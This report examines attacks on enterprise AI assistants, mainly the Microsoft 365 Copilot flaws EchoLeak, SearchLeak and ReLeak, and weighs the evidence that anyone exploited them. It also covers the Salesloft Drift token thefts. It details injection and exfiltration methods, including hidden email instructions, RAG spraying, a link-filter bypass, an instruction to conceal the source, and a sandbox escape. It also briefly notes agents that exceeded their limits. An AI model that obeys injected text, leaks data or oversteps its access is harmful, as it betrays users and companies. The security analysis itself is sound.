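# Attacks on enterprise AI assistants and business agents: the evidence from real incidents

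## What counts as an attack on a business AI assistant

An enterprise assistant is an AI system that answers an employee's requests using company data such as email, chats and files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, is a prominent example. In January 2026 Microsoft had 15 million paid seats for it among 450 million commercial subscribers, according to Foley's *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026). That October, Microsoft's chief executive told investors that daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year, but the company did not disclose a new user total, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

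A business agent is an AI system that carries out business tasks with its own access to tools or accounts. Examples include a sales chat agent on a company's website, a résumé screener and a coding agent that edits the company's software. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, an ordinary AI system gets a task and often finishes it in an exchange or two, while an agent gets a goal and works towards it over many steps, picking its tools as it goes. The distinction is less clear in products, since companies can now add agents to Copilot.

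Both kinds of system are useful because of what they can access. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's privacy documentation, Copilot can draw on a user's documents, emails, calendar, chats, meetings and contacts, but it shows only material that the user already has permission to view. This limits what Copilot can reveal, but not by much in a company where everybody can open everything. A business agent may also hold its own credentials, usually OAuth tokens, which let one application act in another on a user's behalf without a password. A sales agent, for example, might hold a token for the customer database that works at any hour.

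### Why text can mislead a model

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that turns such a model into an agent. The model first receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The system may fetch some documents, and the model may write out a plan. The model then generates a "tool call", which names a tool, such as a mailbox search, and the values to give it. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats.

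All of this material is in the model's context. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model still processes them as a single sequence.

Suppose a company's accounts clerk asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's email about a late delivery. The email contains a paragraph in white text on a white background, which the clerk cannot see but the software passes to the model with the rest of the message. The paragraph contains instructions for any AI system that reads it to include in the summary a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. If the model follows these instructions, the clerk gets a false payment notice from the company's own software, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it.

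The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It is an *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker placed it in material the model would read, here an email, and never had access to the assistant. In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as any visitor can with a public chat agent. In a more harmful version, the paragraph asks the assistant to search the mailbox for a contract and send the contents to an outside address. That would be exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation to a place the attacker controls. Because the clerk only asked for a summary, it would also be a zero-click attack, one that needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product.

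Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem nearly thirty years old in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly built website runs them. Engineers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it can never treat the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can get to act for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what it can do when someone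 confuses it. One proposal is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The clerk's assistant would then lose its access to the mailbox search while it was reading the supplier's email.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini models, but that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Some cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and some made the agent refuse so readily that it was no use for complicated work.

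There is little doubt that these systems can be vulnerable, but reasoning about how models work cannot establish how often anyone has exploited them.

### Three ways an assistant can figure in an attack

Manipulating the model with text gets the most attention, but the furniture maker could lose the same contract in two other ways.

A thief could steal the assistant's stored credentials, such as an OAuth token, and use them to download the contract directly from the mail server. This attack doesn't involve the language model, so even a model that nobody could mislead wouldn't prevent it. Attackers used stolen credentials this way in the August 2025 thefts involving Drift, a sales chat agent from Salesloft.

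Or an intruder could get into the clerk's account by ordinary means, such as a stolen password, and then use the assistant as a search tool. Under Microsoft's permission rule, Copilot shows whatever the account has permission to view, so the intruder could presumably ask it where the contracts are, or whether anyone has ever emailed a password. The model is working as designed here, but the intruder can find with a few questions what might have taken days of reading.

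These attacks need different remedies, though news reports tend to call them all "AI breaches". A company can cancel a stolen token or lock an account that an intruder is using, but neither step stops an assistant from following instructions hidden in white text in an email. The attacks also leave different traces. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to record which identity an agent used for each tool call, and whether it was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent was misled or someone used a stolen key.

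An attack can also combine manipulation by text with plain credential theft. For example, poisoned documentation could lead a coding assistant to write a line of code that sends out passwords, which a thief then uses without further help from a model. It seems best to record the manipulation and the theft as separate steps.

Some evidence suggests that simpler attacks are more common. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, credential theft and tampering with software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on the model itself, because the older methods were cheaper and more reliable. But those studies predate most of the agents now in use, and some attacks on the model are also cheap, such as hiding instructions in an email in white text.

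### Five levels of evidence

In December 2026, Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, published *ReLeak* (2026), which describes three ways to make Copilot leak data. Microsoft had already patched all three, and Cato knew of no real attacks that used them, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Two days later, the news site TechRadar covered the same research in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), with a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

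Something similar happened in June with SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that researchers at the security company Varonis found. Okemwa's article (2026) was titled *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, although according to its summary, researchers had found a vulnerability. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, went further and described the attack as "directly causing harm". Anyone counting headlines or database entries would therefore record two data thefts, although the researchers had reported two sets of flaws.

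A five-level scale distinguishes such cases. In the table, "in the wild" means that someone other than an authorised tester carried out the attack against systems in real use.

| Level | What happened | Record that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstration | A researcher showed that an attack works in a test account or with permission | Steps that others can repeat, or the vendor's acknowledgement of the flaw |
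| 2. Planted instruction | Someone found text in the wild that was meant to manipulate an AI system, with no sign that any system read it | The email, web page or file itself, and grounds for ruling out a tester |
| 3. Delivered attempt | The text reached an assistant or agent in real use | A log showing that the system took in that text |
| 4. Successful manipulation | The assistant or agent did what the attacker wanted | The model's input, its output and any tool calls |
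| 5. Confirmed harm | Stolen data, lost money or damage resulted | Confirmation by a victim, vendor or investigator |

There is plenty of evidence at the first level. Wang and colleagues had collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks by October 2025. That count leaves out flaws in commercial products such as EchoLeak, a zero-click vulnerability in Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in 2025, according to The Next Web. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on a bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a two-cent transfer with instructions in the payment description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message. This was a good test of a live risk, run by a company that sells protection against it,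 but it was not a criminal attack.

The phishing emails that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026 are an example of the second level. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they combined an ordinary lure for the human reader with hidden instructions for any AI system that might summarise the inbox. In one real example, very close to the clerk's case, a hidden block in an invoice email told the AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. The emails are solid evidence that somebody is attempting such attacks, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no assistant that acted on the text. Even the third level is uncertain, because an email can land in a mailbox that no assistant reads.

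A source can provide strong evidence at one level and none at the next, and the missing evidence is easy to misread in either direction. Cato's research is first-hand evidence that the three attacks worked. Cato said it knew of no exploitation, but it is unlikely to have had access to the Copilot records of every company that uses the product.

Customers hold most of those records. Copilot stores each prompt and response along with citations to the material behind the answer, and administrators can search them, as Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* confirms for the August 2026 version of Microsoft's guidance. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, the company has no standing access to customer data for reviewing abuse. Some company's archive may therefore contain proof of a successful manipulation that no one has looked for. The proof may also be gone,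 since Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a manipulated context may exist only briefly, and that the six months for which EU law requires certain logs to be kept could run out before anyone notices a slow attack. The EU's duty to report serious AI incidents won't necessarily fill the gap, because it applies only when a compromise causes actual harm. If the clerk had phoned the supplier before paying, the assistant would still have been manipulated, but the public would probably never hear of it.

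The levels form a sequence only when an attacker manipulates the assistant through text. When a thief uses a stolen token, a company can fully confirm the harm even though levels two to four don't apply, because no one planted text or misled the model. Each case therefore needs two labels, its route and its level, since "confirmed harm" alone doesn't show whether prompt injection was involved.

### What falls outside

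Criminals also use AI to write phishing emails or find security flaws in ordinary software. These attacks are serious, but the AI is the attacker's tool, and the victim may not even have an assistant.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security incidents, in which a malicious outsider attacks the AI system, from cases in which an agent oversteps by itself. They mention recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The damage to the victim could look much the same as in an attack, but no outsider instructed the agent.

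Accidental leaks don't count either. If an assistant shows a junior employee the salary list because someone saved it in a folder open to the whole company, the company has a permissions problem, but nobody has attacked it. The case would count if an intruder exploited the same folder.

The cases are meant to show how often outsiders have attacked enterprise assistants and business agents in the wild, by which route, and how far up the scale the evidence goes. The evidence up to the end of 2025 needs to stay separate from what 2026 added, because Copilot's daily use multiplied in between, and a statement that nobody had yet seen a certain kind of attack may have been true in 2025 but out of date in 2026.

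## EchoLeak and its successors: Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws found by researchers

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft closed it in May, and the two companies made it public on 11 June. Researchers have since found several similar flaws in Copilot, and nobody has publicly identified a victim of any of them. The lack of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that Microsoft and the researchers could have detected an attack.

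### How the attack worked

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, starts with how Copilot answers questions. Before the model writes anything, other software searches the user's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and adds it to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but the search covers their email, which can come from anyone.

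The attacker's email first had to get past a filter that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. Ravia's team addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the filter let the email through. Many genuine office emails also ask people to collect and pass on information, so a filter strict enough to stop this one would presumably stop many of those too.

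The email then stayed in the inbox until Copilot's search retrieved it. Such search systems usually cut long documents into chunks and convert each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then pick the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. An email about one subject would therefore come up only when the employee asked about that subject, so the team wrote a long email with many sections. Each section was headed as a guide to a common office matter, such as onboarding or leave, and contained the same instructions. If the accounts clerk asked Copilot how to book a holiday, the section on leave could come up.

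Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", and the team had considered a subtler version. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, randomly changing characters in a text cut its similarity to the original to as little as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. Two phrases on unrelated subjects, greeting cards and the philosophy of science, scored higher. The team expected a language model to understand the altered text anyway, so an attacker could in theory spread copies of it across every subject an employee might ask about. But nobody outside Microsoft knew which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings worked well enough.

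Once the search had picked out the email, the attacker's text and the company's private data were in the same context. The attacker instructed the model to take the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it. It is the "confused deputy" problem that David C described, since an email sender with no privileges uses an assistant that has the employee's privileges.

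The team still had to get the data out, and Copilot couldn't send email by itself. Their first idea was to have Copilot put a link in its answer that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen information in its address. Web servers normally record every address that visitors request, so the attacker could read the information in the log. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its software recognised only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the simple formatting code that chatbots use, so the team used a different one.

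That version needed a click, whereas browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft had prepared for this with a content security policy, which let the Copilot page load images only from listed domains. The list excluded the attacker's server but included several of Microsoft's own services. The team looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request and found a SharePoint feature, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The team then found a Teams feature that needed no invitation. When the browser requested the image through Teams, Teams fetched it from the attacker's server, sending the private data as part of the address.

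Finally, the email included an instruction not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

The attack had limits. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article that broke the story, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning a user's email in the background, which suggests that the attack would begin when the email arrived. In Ravia's account and in the academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, the employee first asks Copilot a question. If they are right, an employee who never used Copilot was not exposed. The attacker could take only what was in the model's context at that moment, such as the chat history and documents the search had retrieved, not the whole mailbox. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved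 the email in response to questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. According to Willison, a system becomes vulnerable to such attacks when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and some way to send data out. Microsoft had tried to stop Copilot from sending data out, but the researchers found a method it had not blocked.

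### Five months to a fix

Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that the team took about three months to figure out how Copilot worked internally. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw being new, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

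According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot's answers might then miss something relevant.

EchoLeak's number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Its record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), contains two severity scores: 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both organisations judged that an outsider could easily carry out the attack over the internet, without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage would spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data as well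 as read it.

Neither score measures whether anybody used the flaw. The same record includes a figure from EPSS, an automated system that estimates the chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, EPSS put that chance at about 7% for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw about eighteen months earlier.

### What "no customers affected" could mean

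In a statement to Fortune, Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Goldman paraphrases Microsoft as saying that its customers were unaffected. Microsoft emailed nearly the same statement to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Gruss told the same outlet that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted a customer.

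Microsoft's formal advisory lists "No" under "Exploited", according to the copy in the vulnerability database exploitDog, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft had no evidence of exploitation and that no customers had been affected. The claims that nobody exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected cover every company that used Copilot, so they go further than saying Microsoft had no evidence of exploitation.

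In the summary of Ravia's article, Aim is "not aware of any customers being impacted to date", a modest claim that is surely true. Later, the article says that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". That is firmer than Microsoft's statement to Fortune, though Microsoft may have told Aim more in private. Reddy and Gujral also write that there was no evidence of exploitation, but they rely on press coverage for Microsoft's position, so their paper isn't independent confirmation.

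The vulnerability record contains the entry "Exploitation: none", but this may not be independent support for Microsoft's "No". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the entry on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. In its guide to these ratings, CISA (2022) defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The guide has no "unknown" option, and where the facts are unclear, CISA picks the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events. Its suggested sources include threat reports, bulletins from industry groups and the vendor's own notification, so CISA may have repeated Microsoft's answer.

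CISA's guide also calls for a date on each answer, because the state of exploitation often changes. The database last updated the EchoLeak record in November 2026, but the entry was still the one from the first week.

Microsoft comes closest to defining "No" in its Exploitability Index, which tells customers how likely an attack on a given flaw is. The top rating, "Exploitation detected", means that Microsoft "is aware of an instance" of exploitation, so "No" presumably means that it is aware of none. Microsoft bases the ratings partly on telemetry, the data its products collect automatically, but it doesn't promise to search that data for each flaw. It also doesn't update the index when information emerges months later, because by then most customers have decided which updates to install. If a company discovered today that someone had used EchoLeak against it in March 2025, the rating might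 well stay the same.

So the "No" could rest on a thorough search or on very little. Microsoft was in a better position to search than most software makers, because Copilot runs on its servers and the stolen data would have left through its own Teams service. Engineers who knew the method could have looked for Teams requests that carried unusual text to unfamiliar addresses. They would have needed logs going back to when the flaw first appeared, if those still existed, and a way to distinguish Aim's tests from anyone else's attempts. Alternatively, the "No" may rest only on a lack of complaints from customers and reports from security companies, which is weak evidence when a zero-click attack hides its own source.

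Microsoft did not say which it was, either to Fortune or in the advisory. It could have done so in one sentence, for example by saying that it had searched its Teams logs for a stated period and found only the researchers' accounts. Its statement to Fortune also fits a third reading, in which Microsoft concluded from the timing alone that customers were safe, because it had fixed the flaw before the public knew about it.

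Microsoft's later advisories suggest that "No" is a routine entry. In May 2026 the company published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, about a Copilot flaw that one of its own employees had found. The advisory has the same title as the one for EchoLeak, the same paragraph explaining that Microsoft has already dealt with the problem, and the same "No". Microsoft also rated the maturity of the exploit code for both flaws as "unproven", although Aim had privately given it a working demonstration of EchoLeak. The rating may have meant only that no code was public. The "No" may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft investigated.

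### Why the timing of the fix matters

There is a better reason than Microsoft's statement to think that few people, if any, exploited EchoLeak.

With ordinary software, publishing a fix can help attackers. Microsoft notes in its Exploitability Index that many researchers take its updates apart on the day of release and write code that exploits the flaws they find. Criminals can do the same and then attack any customer who hasn't yet installed the update. With EchoLeak, there was no update to take apart, and the method no longer worked on any customer by the time Ravia's article explained it.

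The remaining possible attackers are people who found the flaw independently before May 2025. Aim's researchers needed about three months to understand Copilot, and then had to get past several safeguards in turn. A well-funded group could certainly have done the same, and Willison's remark about a dozen earlier products suggests that the general idea was common knowledge. But such a group would have had good reason to use the flaw rarely and quietly, against valuable targets. Mass exploitation before the fix therefore seems unlikely, but nobody outside Microsoft can say much about whether a few careful thefts took place.

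The argument applies only to copies of the exact method. Ravia's article also listed every domain from which Copilot's page could load images, including that of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Researchers later used Bing to get data out in two of the Copilot attacks they published in 2026.

### The flaws of 2026

The first of those was Varonis's SearchLeak. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, it combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search: a prompt injection, a timing error in the software that cleans up Copilot's output before the browser displays it, and a flaw that let an attacker make Bing's servers fetch an address the attacker chose. The attack could take emails, calendar entries and files. Varonis's own article, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), adds one-time login codes, which could help an intruder get into other accounts.

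SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, so it was not a zero-click attack, but the victim didn't have to type anything. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the usual advice to check where a link goes would not have helped. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, and it again entered "No" under "Exploited".

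Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5 and EchoLeak 9.3, but the gap exaggerates the difference between them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored EchoLeak 7.5, and its scoring factors for EchoLeak differ from Microsoft's for SearchLeak only in that SearchLeak requires the user to click.

Varonis followed in August with CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, this chain of flaws could be exploited through malicious links and "memory poisoning", which means planting material in what an assistant remembers between conversations. An ordinary injection lasts only while its text stays in the context, but a poisoned memory can affect answers to questions the user asks much later, which would also make it harder for an investigator to trace an answer to its cause. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch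 on its servers too.

ReLeak, in December, was the work of much the same team as EchoLeak. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Ravia now leads Cato's AI research group. The fullest description is by Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. All three ReLeak attacks began like EchoLeak, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question, and Microsoft's filter stopped none of them. They differed in how the data left:

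- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing fetched the image and so passed the data to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link loaded with the data, and Microsoft's own background processing of the file later sent the data out.
- Copilot ran a short program that sent the data straight to an outside server. It has a code interpreter for tasks such as calculations, which runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around the block.

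Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Copilot's ability to write files and run code had given attackers two ways to get data out that the EchoLeak attack did not use. A year later, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the code interpreter route within about seven weeks, but the Bing route stayed open for 87 to 109 days after the report. Anyone else who found it could have used it during that time. Cato published its research 18 days after the last fix, so the argument from timing applies to ReLeak as well as EchoLeak.

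The table compares EchoLeak with flaws from 2026.

| Flaw | Finder | Fixed | What the victim had to do | Statement about exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | May 2025 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Microsoft: "No"; Aim knew of no affected customers |
| CVE-2026-26129 | A Microsoft employee | By 7 May 2026 | Nothing, by Microsoft's scoring | Microsoft: "No" |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | By 4 June 2026 | Click a microsoft.com link | Microsoft: "No" |
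| ReLeak, code interpreter | Cato Networks | 17 September 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Cato knew of none |
| ReLeak, saved files | Cato Networks | 11 November 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Cato knew of none |
| ReLeak, Bing image | Cato Networks | 15 November 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Cato knew of none |

The number of flaws that become public depends a good deal on how many people are looking, so the run of disclosures in 2026 doesn't show that attacks were increasing or prove that Copilot was getting less secure. Two groups of researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, and their employers sell security products and gain from the publicity. The flaws were still real, since Microsoft fixed them.

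Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. In June 2025, Gruss worried that a flaw like EchoLeak might affect Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. That September, another security company, Noma Security, published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that began with instructions entered in a company's public sales enquiry form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent could send customer records out in an image address. The address used a domain that Salesforce still trusted after its registration had lapsed, and Noma had bought it for about five dollars. In December 2025, Noma published GeminiJack, a similar attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that began with a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. Like the Copilot attacks, both were demonstrations by researchers.

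### How demonstrations turn into attacks in the news

All of these flaws are at level 1 on the five-level scale, though the coverage could easily have given readers a different impression.

The TechRadar headline about ReLeak is the clearest case, because it refers to "hackers" and a "campaign". Security researchers often call themselves hackers, so that word could be innocent, but in security reporting a "campaign" means a series of real attacks by one group. The reporter, Fadilpašić, had covered CoSnitch for the same site in August, under a headline that credited "experts". A reader who saw both headlines might conclude that in December criminals had started using what researchers had discovered in the summer.

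Windows Central used the line about "attackers" who tricked Copilot as the social media title for Okemwa's article on SearchLeak. The article's main headline called SearchLeak an "exploit", so the people most likely to be misled were those who saw the link in a feed and didn't open it. TechRadar's headline about EchoLeak described Copilot as "targeted" in an attack, but the article reported that Microsoft had no evidence of one.

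Headline verbs can also mislead readers about whether data was stolen. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, uses "exposed" in the headline, but the article's summary is that SearchLeak "could have enabled" theft. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens by explaining that attackers *could* have used the method. Security professionals take "exposed" and "enabled" to mean that the data was within reach, but most other people would think someone had taken it.

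Academic writing can also blur the difference between a demonstrated flaw and an actual attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle, and in their introduction they describe it as the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Yet they write that Aim found the flaw privately and that Microsoft patched it before release, which "prevented harm". They evidently use "real-world" to mean that the product was real. Someone who cited only the subtitle could misreport a laboratory test as an actual theft.

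Faisal's article on ReLeak has a smaller, less obvious inconsistency. In the summary, Microsoft "says no customers were affected", but in the body, Cato is the company that knows of no affected customers. The difference matters because Microsoft runs the servers and could have checked its logs, while Cato could not.

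## The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy customer records from many organisations. Several of Drift's customers found the theft in their own records and published what they had lost, whereas nobody has named a victim of the Copilot flaws. The case is therefore confirmed harm, the top level of the scale. It is debatable whether this was an attack on an AI agent, because nobody reported that the thieves had misled Drift's language model or even sent it a message.

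### Why a chat agent held keys to customer records

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought the chatbot company Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Drift's agent talked to visitors on a company's website and, as Krebs on Security (2025) explains, turned the conversations into sales leads in Salesforce, the cloud service where many companies keep their customer records. The internet security company Cloudflare, for example, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it.

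Drift had to save leads to the customer's Salesforce account without an employee present, so an administrator approved the connection once and Drift used an OAuth token from then on. Anyone who steals such a token can get into the account without the password or the second login step.

Drift kept tokens for all the customers that had made this connection. It could also connect to hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure, and it held tokens for those too. A single break-in at Drift could therefore give an attacker access to accounts at many companies.

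### How the thieves reached the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and published the main findings on 6 September in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the rented computers that Drift ran on, and took the OAuth tokens stored there.

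The GitHub account is the earliest point of entry investigators have established. According to Mandiant's final summary, the intrusion began on 22 March and the intruders used GitHub personal access tokens, which work in place of a developer's password. How they got those tokens is still unexplained.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* listed other unanswered questions in September, including how the intruders moved from GitHub to AWS. The final summary records the theft of "environment variable secrets", meaning keys and passwords that a program reads from its settings, and the clean-up included replacing secrets found in the code. One of these secrets may well have been a key to AWS, although Salesloft hasn't confirmed this.

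Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual review of the firm's investigations, describes the same sequence as a general pattern, in which attackers obtain a personal access token, scan the code for keys, use those keys to enter the cloud systems, and find customers' tokens there. Attackers don't need to converse with the chat agent at any step. Mandiant says such intrusions often begin on a developer's computer, but the review doesn't establish that the Salesloft intrusion did.

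### Ten days of exports

Google's threat intelligence team published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on 26 August. The team called the group UNC6395, where "UNC" marks a group that Google has not yet categorised, and dated the thefts from 8 August or earlier to at least 18 August. Tyler McLellan, who co-wrote Google's advisory, explains in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The group then used a program to automate the theft from each organisation.

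Cloudflare (2025) published the fullest account by a victim, with times to the second. On the evening of 12 August, the thieves logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and, one second later, requested a list of every type of record in it. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases, counted its accounts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, they returned on 16 August to count the support cases.

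The thieves ran the main export from a new network address on 17 August, between 11:11:56 and 11:15:18. They took the text of Cloudflare's support cases, but no attachments, and deleted the export job from Salesforce 24 seconds after it finished.

The stolen support cases could contain credentials, because customers who need help often paste in logs and settings, and sometimes a password or a key. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the group mainly wanted these credentials. After each export, it searched the data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large amounts of data. Such searches are easy to automate because long-term AWS keys, for example, begin with AKIA.

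Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it in much the same way and found 104 of its API tokens, which let a customer's software control Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. When Google published its advisory, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the investigations it had under way. The victims confirmed that data was stolen. Further break-ins using the stolen credentials were a serious possibility, but none of these accounts confirms one.

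### Who was affected

Austin Larsen, the advisory's lead author, told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Salesforce said on the same day that the thefts had affected a "small number of customers". Both could be true, given how many customers Salesforce has. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Most of the victims are therefore known only from Google's estimate. The difference between 22 and 700 doesn't show that Google exaggerated, because many companies never announce a breach.

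Several of the companies that disclosed thefts sell security products. Curry (2025), in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident*, reported that the thieves had taken business contact details, licensing information and parts of some support cases from Zscaler, and that the company had found no misuse. Zscaler added the support case details in updates on 3 and 7 September, so its first statement had understated the loss. Palo Alto Networks confirmed a similar loss in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) and said it was contacting a limited number of customers whose exposed data might be more sensitive.

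The thefts also affected Google Workspace. On 28 August, Google announced that the group had stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to read email in "a very small number" of Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift. The software company Elastic had one email account exposed through the Drift Email connection, but its Salesforce records were untouched.

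This discovery contradicted what Salesloft had told its customers. Its first notice, around 20 August, said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were not affected, and a later notice repeated this. After the announcement about Drift Email, Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the service as potentially compromised. Salesloft presumably believed what it said, and it was better placed than any customer to know. Its mistake is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Microsoft's unexplained "No" on EchoLeak.

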